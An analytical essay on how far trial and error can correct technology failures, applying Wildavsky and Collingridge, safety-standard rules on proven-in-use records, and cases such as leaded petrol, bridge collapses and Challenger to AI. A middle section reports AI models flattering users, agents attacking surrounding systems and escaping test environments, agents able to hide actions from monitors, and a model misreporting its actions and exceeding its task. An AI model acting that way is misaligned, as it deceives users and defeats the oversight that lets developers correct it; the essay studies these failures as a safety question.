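Sending an update to a few customers first is trial and error on a small scale. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies usually become safer this way, by taking risks, making mistakes and learning from them. He called this strategy resilience. The alternative is anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his ideas, quotes him calling the two approaches "trial and error" and "trial without error".

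Anticipation only works if people predict the right dangers, and it can also backfire. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky warned that if governments ban a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, firms may replace it with one that people know much less about. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to American Scientist, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the Three Mile Island accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

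Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, so people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. The paper was discussing societies that lose confidence in their institutions, but the same reasoning applies wherever the danger is real. An optimist who cites Wildavsky on AI therefore has to show that people could recover from AI's errors.

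*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) explains why recovery gets harder with time. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know the effects, the technology is hard to change because of entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale. Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could later reverse or correct, rather than look to better forecasting for the answer.

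Together, the two theories suggest that people can correct a technology's failures under five conditions:

1. **Visible.** Somebody notices that something has gone wrong.
2. **Limited.** The damage leaves people able to respond.
3. **Traceable.** Investigators can find the cause.
4. **Reversible.** People can still withdraw or repair the technology.
5. **Quickly reported.** Those who notice the failure tell those who can act before a worse one happens.

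Jetliners meet all five conditions, so their makers could learn from each crash. When a technology doesn't meet a condition, correcting its failures can take most of a century.

### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923, after the engineer Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 the compound killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Sellers suspended sales in 1925, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926.

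The poisoning of workers was a visible failure, and factories handled the compound more carefully afterwards. The larger harm came from small amounts of lead in exhaust fumes, which lowered children's intelligence and contributed to heart disease in adults. Both have many other causes, so no doctor could trace a single patient's condition to petrol. Reporting was also poor because the lead industry paid for much of the research.

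The United States began to restrict leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to install, and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated that ending its use would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Leaded petrol is hard to reconcile with the claim that no modern technology has caused a catastrophe, because it permanently harmed a large share of humanity, although the harm to most individuals was small.

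Midgley also led the team that introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants. CFCs replaced gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which sometimes poisoned people when refrigerators leaked. They made refrigerators safer, but they also fit Wildavsky's warning about replacing a known danger with an unknown one.

Damage to the ozone layer was hard to detect even after chemists warned of it in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. A NASA satellite had already measured the low ozone values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, in 1987, 57 years after CFCs were first sold but only two years after the hole was reported. Rich countries had largely stopped making CFCs by 1996 and the rest by 2010. The gases stay in the air for decades, so scientists expect the Antarctic hole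 to close only around 2066.

Optimists can fairly count the ozone treaty as a success. People found the cause and acted before the damage became catastrophic, but they were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on ozone, pointed out that manufacturers could have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, and he thought using it would have caused an ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

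### Corrections that AI developers have made

OpenAI's fastest correction took about five days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The update caused the model to flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The release finished on Friday, and by Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

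The failure was visible, and OpenAI still had the old version and could trace the fault to one update. The case suggests that software running on a company's own computers partly escapes Collingridge's dilemma, since OpenAI changed a product that hundreds of millions of people already used. But users' attachment to a model can make it hard to withdraw. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers after users protested.

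OpenAI had first tried the April update on a small group of users, who liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went by the users' reaction. A staged release won't reveal a fault that the first users like. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the problem probably came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI has since promised to treat flattery as a reason to block a launch. Restoring the old version couldn't undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

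The corrections of 2026 were slower and dealt with more serious failures. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good outputs, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors picking up suspicious activity, whereas in July the alert took eight days. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so a developer short of computing power has a reason to cut it.

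According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller ones. To test whether the repair had worked, it gave models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and planted a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. With the usual safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence about whether the July failure would recur, but weaker evidence about related failures, because an early version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. The versions and tests differed, so both results may be right.

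In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to escape from their test environments. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training now runs without internet access. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

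OpenAI's agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the error in the source code in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version, so its users remained exposed for months.

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes its performance and cost but gives no test results on deception, so it does not show how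 far OpenAI had corrected the fault.

| Correction | Reason | How long it took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Flattery | About five days from the start of the release | Users got the previous version back |
| First training pause, summer 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Second training pause, September 2026 | Agent reached the internet | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
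| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Deception, exceeding its authority | About seven weeks to a successor | GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |

The July and September failures fit the definition of a correctable failure, since people noticed both and the second did less harm than the first. But the second came only about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new rules. The pauses were also voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the commitment in February 2026. A developer that expects its rivals to keep going has a reason not to stop, the effect of competition that Collingridge described.

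### Failures that people can't take back

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. After the GPT-4o episode, Paul Roetzer, who runs the Marketing AI Institute, said of open models that "you can't roll these things back". Weights can also leak. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers limited access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

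Being unable to recall a published model matters more when its users don't want it repaired. If the model flatters people, the developer can release a better version, and most users will probably switch. But a person who wants a model's help making a weapon will keep the old version. Defenders can still sometimes prevent harm by patching software or screening orders for dangerous materials, and publishing weights lets outside researchers look for faults. However, these responses take time, and the developer can't give defenders more time by withdrawing the model.

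A failure that takes power away from people is worse, because it also takes away their ability to correct failures. If AI systems controlled the computers, money and communications that people would need to stop them, noticing the mistake wouldn't help. A government could also lose control gradually, by handing one decision after another to AI because it is faster and rivals are doing the same, until few officials could do the work themselves. Reversing all of these steps at once might then be impossible, even if each one had looked reversible.

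Developers can practise for an uncorrectable failure in simulations or with weaker systems, but they can't learn from a real one and try again. Wildavsky and Weiner's argument for anticipation therefore applies.

### Turbojets and perpetual motion

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, take nearly opposite views of how far trial and error can correct the failures of advanced AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract their arguments from separate interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The two men weren't answering each other, so either might have conceded something in a debate.

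LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers began building without a general theory of safety and refined over decades until it was reliable. He expects AI to develop in the same way, starting with systems as clever as a cat, with developers adding guardrails as they go. If some systems go rogue, he argues, people can use the good ones against them. He also holds that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough.

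Yampolskiy compares lasting control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which physics rules out. He argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more, which nobody has achieved. Mathematical proofs about software never give complete certainty, least of all when a system can rewrite itself or store parts of its code elsewhere. He says people can recover from a computer network break-in but not from an existential failure.

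Koçak and colleagues find seven points of conflict and trace them to three questions:

- Will capability grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to a failure that allows no second chance?

Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, so their dispute is about how the world works. Koçak and colleagues classify the clash between the turbojet and the perpetual motion machine as a consequence of the question about gradual growth. That seems only half right, because gradual growth gives people time to respond to a failure but doesn't ensure that they will survive it. The turbojet improved slowly, and a crash also killed at most the people on board and some on the ground. Language models also sorted the arguments into root questions. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of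 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they didn't check the sorting.

Yampolskiy sets a stricter standard than safety requires. People can live with bugs as long as none is catastrophic, and even a risk of catastrophe that never reaches zero can be small in total if it keeps shrinking. If the risk is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it starts at 1% and corrections reduce it by a tenth each year, the yearly risks never add up to more than 0.01 / 0.1, or 10%, however long people use the technology. If corrections halve it each year, the total is only about 2%. No law of physics rules out a risk that shrinks like this, so by making the comparison with perpetual motion, Yampolskiy assumes what he needs to prove.

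LeCun's argument depends on the risk falling, but the history he cites doesn't show that it will. Turbojets became safer because engineers learned from crashes while the engines' basic job stayed the same. AI systems gain new abilities every few months, and each new ability can create risks that earlier corrections didn't address. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. If such systems make progress much faster, developers will have less time to learn from each one. Some past countermeasures also came too late, such as those against leaded petrol, which followed decades of permanent harm.

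The two positions apply to different failures, and some failures fall between them.

| Kind of failure | Condition most likely to be missing | Whose argument fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour in a model that its developer hosts | None, in most cases | LeCun's |
| Agents that break out during testing | Quick reporting | LeCun's, if monitoring keeps improving |
| Slow harm to many users, such as loss of skills | Visibility and traceability | LeCun's, though repair could take decades |
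| Misuse of published weights | Reversibility | LeCun's for small attacks, Yampolskiy's for a catastrophic one |
| A system that hides its own failures | Visibility | Depends on whether monitors can still catch it |
| People losing the power to respond | Limited damage | Yampolskiy's |

Systems that hide their failures matter most to the dispute because LeCun's method depends on seeing small failures before large ones. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is encouraging, since testers caught the model misreporting its actions before the public could use it. But deception is harder to correct than a cracked window frame. If developers train a model until their tests find no more deception, the model may have become honest or learned to deceive in ways the tests miss, and the results would look the same either way.

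## Working out how much of a record carries over after a change

When a developer replaces one AI model with another, the old model has a record of use and the new one has almost none. Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades in the software that runs chemical plants, trains and cars, and they have written rules for when an old version's record still counts as evidence about a new one. Those rules are much stricter than the usual argument that AI will be safe because past technologies were.

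### What has to stay the same

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down a plant when it overheats. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and SIL 4 less than one in 100 million. Makers normally have to follow the design methods in the standard. A company that wants to use a component built without those methods can instead argue that the component is "proven in use", meaning that its past operation shows it is reliable enough.

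The IEC explained the conditions in a text on the standard's first edition, which Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reprints:

1. The component has worked under the same conditions as the new ones, or sufficiently close to them.
2. If the conditions differ in any way, analysis and tests show that hidden faults are unlikely enough.
3. The record is long enough to support the claimed failure rate, and somebody collected the failures adequately.
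4. Assessors take into account how complex and novel the component is, and what a failure would do.
5. The company uses only those functions of the component that meet the requirements.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), from a British industry group, adds that the user needs records of firmware revisions and a system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. For example, a monitor in a driverless car can fail safely by braking unnecessarily or dangerously by not braking for a pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows that records without such detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A list that shows only whether each technology caused a catastrophe has even less detail.

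Carmakers have a similar rule in ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the record for the most critical functions must show less than one incident in a billion hours, which is also the American standard for critical systems in airliners. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that the software and chip should be identical to the ones used to build up the record. Retraining a machine-learning component changes its software, so the record has to start again, which can stop makers from improving these components quickly.

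The rules are strict because software doesn't fail from wear. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) describes a software fault as present from the start and doing nothing until some input triggers it. Failures look random only because the software's environment supplies inputs more or less at random. The record therefore reflects both the software and its environment, and it supports a prediction only while both stay much the same. Even after a bug fix, the software usually counts as a different component for this purpose.

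The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. As they got faster, the conditions of use changed, although nobody had moved or altered the machine.

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight in June 1996 because of software reused from Ariane 4. Ariane 4 flew 116 times in its career, and none of its three losses came from this software. Engineers had relied on Ariane 4's record to cut back on testing. But Ariane 5 accelerated sideways faster, which produced a number too large for the software to convert. The main and backup units both crashed, and the autopilot treated their error messages as flight data. A longer record on Ariane 4 would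 not have revealed the fault, because Ariane 4 never flew that kind of path.

Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, invents a case in which a maker's temperature sensors have run for half a million hours without a failure. In the plants that used them, extreme heat and caustic fumes were rare, and operators shut the plant down after each episode, which also restarted the sensor. A new customer's plant has these conditions for a few hours every day and doesn't shut down. Its sensor also has new chips, which report errors more often in such conditions. The reports fill a small area of memory that only a restart clears, so the sensor fails about once every two weeks, while SIL 1 allows about one failure in eleven years. Nobody knew that the restarts had protected the old sensors, because the maker's data didn't show it. Ladkin objects that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508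 would have accepted the record, because it requires only "sufficiently similar" use.

Even when nothing changes, a clean record supports only a modest claim. If a component fails on average once in 100,000 hours, its chance of running for 300,000 hours without a failure is e⁻³, or about 5%. So 300,000 clean hours give about 95% confidence that a component meets SIL 1. (Ladkin says 90%, which is too low.) The same confidence takes 3 million clean hours for SIL 2 and 300 million for SIL 4, or about 34,000 years for a single unit.

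An IEC (2016) specification lets companies claim that existing software is proven in use only for SIL 1 and SIL 2 functions. The rules therefore give the least weight to past operation where a failure would do the most harm. They may change soon, because IEC (2026) lists a third edition of the standard with a revised annex on proven in use. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November, and the 61508 Association expects it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

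### Counting winter driving as evidence about summer

Assessors often count an old record in full or throw it away. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to count part of it. In its example, a driverless car has driven in a city through the autumn and winter without a failure and will now drive there in spring and summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but the mix of scenarios (short stretches of driving, such as a left turn in heavy rain) changes. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving.

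The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a *prior*, a probability for every possible failure rate before any evidence comes in. The prior built into Laplace's rule would be hard to defend for a car. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes the conservative version. Assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, then work out the result for the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs, so that the answer errs on the side of caution.

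Here the assessor wants to know how confident to be that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, and starts with these beliefs:

- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- There is an 80% chance that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 summer scenarios.
- There is a 90% chance that its failure rate in summer is no worse than in winter.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor's confidence is 84.4%. If the car has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure, confidence rises to 89.9%. By this calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. The benefit then levels off at a limit that depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, the target and the amount of winter driving. These numbers are assumptions for a worked example, not data from real cars.

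A simple prior that fits all three beliefs makes it easier to see why the benefit levels off. It allows for only four kinds of car. The last column gives each car's chance of completing 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure.

| Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | Starting probability | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 89% |
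| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | Almost zero |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 30% |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 82% |

After a clean record, the probability that the car is good enough for summer is about 85%. Most of the remaining doubt, about 11 percentage points, is the probability that it is the car in the bottom row, which never fails in winter but fails too often in summer. More winter driving can't lower that probability, because that car would pass every winter scenario, and only summer driving can reveal its failures.

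This prior meets every condition that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues state, so the least favourable result can't be higher than 85%, and their 89.9% looks too high. If it is, it overstates how useful winter driving is. Either way, the limit exists because a record can rule out only the faults that the old conditions would have exposed.

### A formula for technologies

The same reasoning applies to a record of safe technologies. Let q be the chance that the mechanisms that kept past technologies safe will also work for the new one. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if they do, and s the risk if they don't. Then:

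risk = q × r + (1 − q) × s

A longer record lowers r but doesn't change s. It raises q only if the added cases resemble the new technology in the respect that might stop the mechanisms from working.

For illustration, suppose that q is 90% and s is 20%. Both numbers are assumptions, though 20% is what Laplace's rule gives after three safe technologies. With a clean record of 24 technologies, the same rule gives an r of about 3.8%, so the risk is 0.9 × 3.8% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 5.5%. With a clean record of 1,000, r is about 0.1% and the risk is about 2.1%. Even an endless record couldn't bring the risk below 2%, because (1 − q) × s stays at 2%.

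| q (illustrative, with s = 20%) | Risk after 24 clean cases | Risk after 1,000 | Risk after an endless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 8.7% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A long record is therefore very useful to someone almost certain that the mechanisms carry over, but nearly useless to someone who thinks the chance is 50%. When q is 90%, the two parts of the risk are equal after 43 clean cases. After that, most of the remaining risk comes from the part that more cases can't reduce.

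Evidence about the mechanisms can then matter more than extra cases. Suppose developers test whether people can stop a new kind of AI agent, and the result is three times as likely if the mechanisms carry over as if they don't. This raises q from 90% to 96% and lowers the 2% minimum to 0.7%. A result that is three times as likely if the mechanisms *don't* carry over lowers q to 75% and raises the minimum to 5%. OpenAI failed for weeks to notice what its agents were doing, which counts against the mechanisms, and its later success with monitors counts for them, though nobody can say exactly how much either should count.

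The value of q also depends on how the mechanisms work together. Suppose that control, slow adoption and repair each have an independent 90% chance of carrying over. If safety needs all three, q is 0.9³, or about 73%. If any one of them is enough, q is 99.9%. The true value is probably closer to the lower figure, because people can't repair a system they no longer control, and slow adoption helps mainly by giving them time for repairs. Independence is also doubtful, since a system capable enough to defeat one safeguard might defeat the others too. The more the mechanisms tend to succeed or fail together, the closer both figures get to 90%.

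People can also disagree about s. Optimists might say that advanced AI would probably be harmless even without the old mechanisms. If they put s at 1%, the minimum falls to 0.1% and a long record matters again. Critics who compare AI with the arrival of a more capable group of people might put s at 80%, which makes the minimum 8%. The formula is also crude because it treats the mechanisms as either working or not, but advanced AI may weaken them without removing them.

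### When the new case is the next AI model

AI developers have begun to borrow the *safety case* from other industries. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that evaluators often have no fixed standard of correct behaviour for an AI system, so the evaluators argue that it is "no worse than baseline". The baseline is usually a human or automated system already in use, and it often has no formal safety certification.

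A developer could also use its previous model as the baseline. It would argue that the new model is safe because millions of people used the old one without a catastrophe and the new one does at least as well in tests. Under the strict reading of proven in use, the old model's record wouldn't count, because the new model is different software. Lee and colleagues point out that when a company builds products on another company's model, the supplier may update the model without notice, so the version in use may no longer be the one in the safety case.

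The winter and summer method is more lenient, but it covers only changes in the surroundings. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself, such as software updates, for future work. Extending the method to a new model would require an estimate of the chance that the new model is no worse than the old one, and recent experience gives little reason to assume 90%. British and OpenAI tests gave conflicting results on whether GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to overstep, and OpenAI learned that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor only by testing it directly.

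People also use a new model differently. They give a more capable model longer tasks and access to more systems, much as the Therac-25's operators began to type faster. The old model's record then comes from easier work than the new model will do.

Repeated comparisons make the problem worse. If a developer is 90% confident that each model is no worse than the one before, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that ten comparisons are all correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Regulators face a similar problem when they approve a medical device because it resembles an earlier one. Developers can partly avoid this problem by comparing every new model with one fixed baseline, although a model from several years ago may be unable to do the tasks that matter most.

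In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases for relying too much on tests shortly before release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test aircraft don't crash. They also note that the case for using safety cases in AI is an inference from other industries. It assumes that those industries' methods will transfer, and it fails if AI developers adopt the term "safety case" without the methods.

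Their criticism supports reasoning from mechanisms, but AI developers will find this harder than aircraft makers do. Aircraft engineers can usually say which decision prevents which failure. Lee and colleagues observe that developers discover what an AI model can do after training it, and can't trace its behaviour to particular parts as engineers can with a wing. Until researchers understand models better, developers will have to rely heavily on tests and records of use, although these are weaker evidence.

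Zhao and colleagues suggest that when the evidence for a system's safety is still thin, operators can restrict what it does and relax the restrictions as it builds up a record of safe operation. For an AI model, this could mean starting with short tasks and no access to important systems. The approach works well for faults that also appear under restrictions. But the restrictions may be part of what keeps the model safe, just as the restarts protected Ladkin's sensors. Each time a developer relaxes them, the conditions change, and the developer again has to work out how much of the model's earlier record carries over.

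## How inferences from records and from mechanisms have gone wrong

The rules for software that is "proven in use" are strict because engineers have often inferred too much from a good record. People who reasoned from mechanisms have made equally bad mistakes. In most of the best-known cases, someone already had information that should have raised doubts.

### Bridges that outgrew their record

In 1846 a British government inspector approved a new iron railway bridge over the River Dee. Its builders had joined cast-iron beams end to end and braced them with wrought-iron ties, a method he opposed. According to a historian quoted by Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004), the inspector virtually admitted that he approved it because so many apparently successful bridges of this type already stood. The Dee bridge had spans of almost 100 feet and was the longest of its type. It collapsed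 in 1847, just after workers added gravel to the roadbed.

The inspector was reasoning by enumerative induction. The Dee Bridge collapse is the earliest case in a pattern that the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker described in 1977. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* reports that they examined 143 structural accidents and found several major collapses in which a well-established type of bridge turned out to have a hidden weakness.

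| Year | Bridge | Type | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Braced cast-iron beams | Beams buckled sideways |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | Wind, with weak bracing |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Compressed members buckled |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Wind set the deck in motion |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Small flaws and welding stresses buckled the plates |

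In Sibly and Walker's explanation of the pattern, designers of the early bridges of a given type can ignore some effect because it matters so little. Later designers build longer and lighter bridges, and the effect grows until it determines whether the bridge stands. By then the profession has forgotten why the design method worked and where its limits were. The engineers follow accepted practice, and the bridge collapses because of what Sibly and Walker called "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

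The history of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State fits this explanation closely. Wind had been wrecking suspension bridges since 1818. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and used stiffening trusses and diagonal cables to hold the deck steady. These measures worked so well that twentieth-century designers stopped worrying about wind setting a deck in motion. They left out the diagonal cables, which they had come to see as redundant, and during the 1930s they made decks shallower and narrower.

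Leon Moisseiff, who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, wanted it to look slender. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge in New York. Its main span was 72 times as long as the deck was wide, more than twice the George Washington's ratio. A deck so light and narrow twisted easily. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of 42 miles an hour twisted the deck until it broke apart. The investigators concluded that Moisseiff had followed the accepted practice of the day.

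In the late 1930s, several other new suspension bridges had already moved in ways their engineers didn't expect, from small ripples in the Golden Gate Bridge to potentially destructive swinging in the Thousand Islands Bridge. Engineers added cables to some of them but couldn't agree on where to attach the cables, because they didn't fully understand the motion. Someone who recorded only whether suspension bridges were still standing would have counted all of these as successes.

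Engineers can sometimes build safely beyond past experience. When the George Washington Bridge opened in 1931, it nearly doubled the longest span in the world, and it still stands. Its great weight helped keep it steady. Moisseiff's span was shorter, but he gave up the weight and width that had been limiting the danger.

The collapses also came 28 to 33 years apart. Sibly and Walker thought this might reflect poor communication between generations of engineers, but they raised the idea for discussion and accepted that the timing could be a coincidence. In the 1990s, Petroski used the pattern to suggest that another major failure might come around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge. No such bridge collapsed. Petroski then pointed to two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which had to close soon after opening because they swayed as people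 walked across.

The footbridges fit the explanation, since their designers had ignored the sideways push of footsteps. But neither fell, and Petroski chose them after the event. The thirty-year cycle is itself an enumerative induction from five cases, and its next test will come around 2030. The explanation behind it has better support, though not from every case. The Tay Bridge's spans were no longer than others of its time, and the president of the court of inquiry called the bridge badly designed, built and maintained. Sibly and Walker also started from accidents, so their study can't show how often designers stretch a proven type without an accident.

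### The Challenger O-rings

NASA had flown 24 Space Shuttle missions without losing a shuttle when *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. All seven astronauts died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, where a pair of rubber O-rings was supposed to seal the gap.

*An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces how NASA and the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to accept damage to the boosters' O-rings. Neither had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

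1. In November 1981, after the second flight, inspectors found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring.
2. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held, and managers treated the difference as a safety margin.
3. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches. It had never sealed, and gas had reached the backup ring.
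4. NASA's booster manager then made the problem a formal obstacle to launching, and waived it for every flight that followed.

One of the corrections made matters worse. Technicians blew air into the joints to check that the rings were sealing, and they raised the pressure of this test over time. The air made holes in the protective putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. As the test pressure in the nozzle joints rose, the share of flights with damage there went from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

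The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Commission, objected in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* to officials who treated earlier flights as evidence of safety. Erosion was a sign that the joint wasn't working as designed, and nobody understood why it varied from flight to flight. He compared their reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Officials had also claimed a "safety factor of three", because on one flight the erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman replied that if a new bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under its expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

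The shuttle's flight record, used properly, would also have been a warning. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. By Laplace's rule, after 24 safe flights the next has a 1 in 26 chance of failing. Feynman also cited the range safety officer's finding that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid rockets had failed. He thought 1 in 50 was a fair rate for mature designs and that special care might achieve 1 in 100. If each of the shuttle's two boosters has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the risk per flight is about 2%, and the chance of 24 flights without a loss is 0.98²⁴, or 62%. The shuttle's clean record was therefore quite likely even if the managers had underestimated the risk by a factor of 2,000.

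Challenger launched in colder conditions than NASA had ever tried. The joint that failed was at about 31°F (−1°C), while the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C) and the coldest ground test at 40°F (4°C). The Commission printed two graphs of damage against temperature, one with only the damaged flights and the other with every flight. The first shows no clear link between cold and damage, because damage to joints of the type that failed had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The engineers had needed the flights without damage to see the pattern. The second graph includes those flights, and it shows that all four launches below 65°F had such damage, while only 3 of the 19 warmer flights with recovered boosters did.

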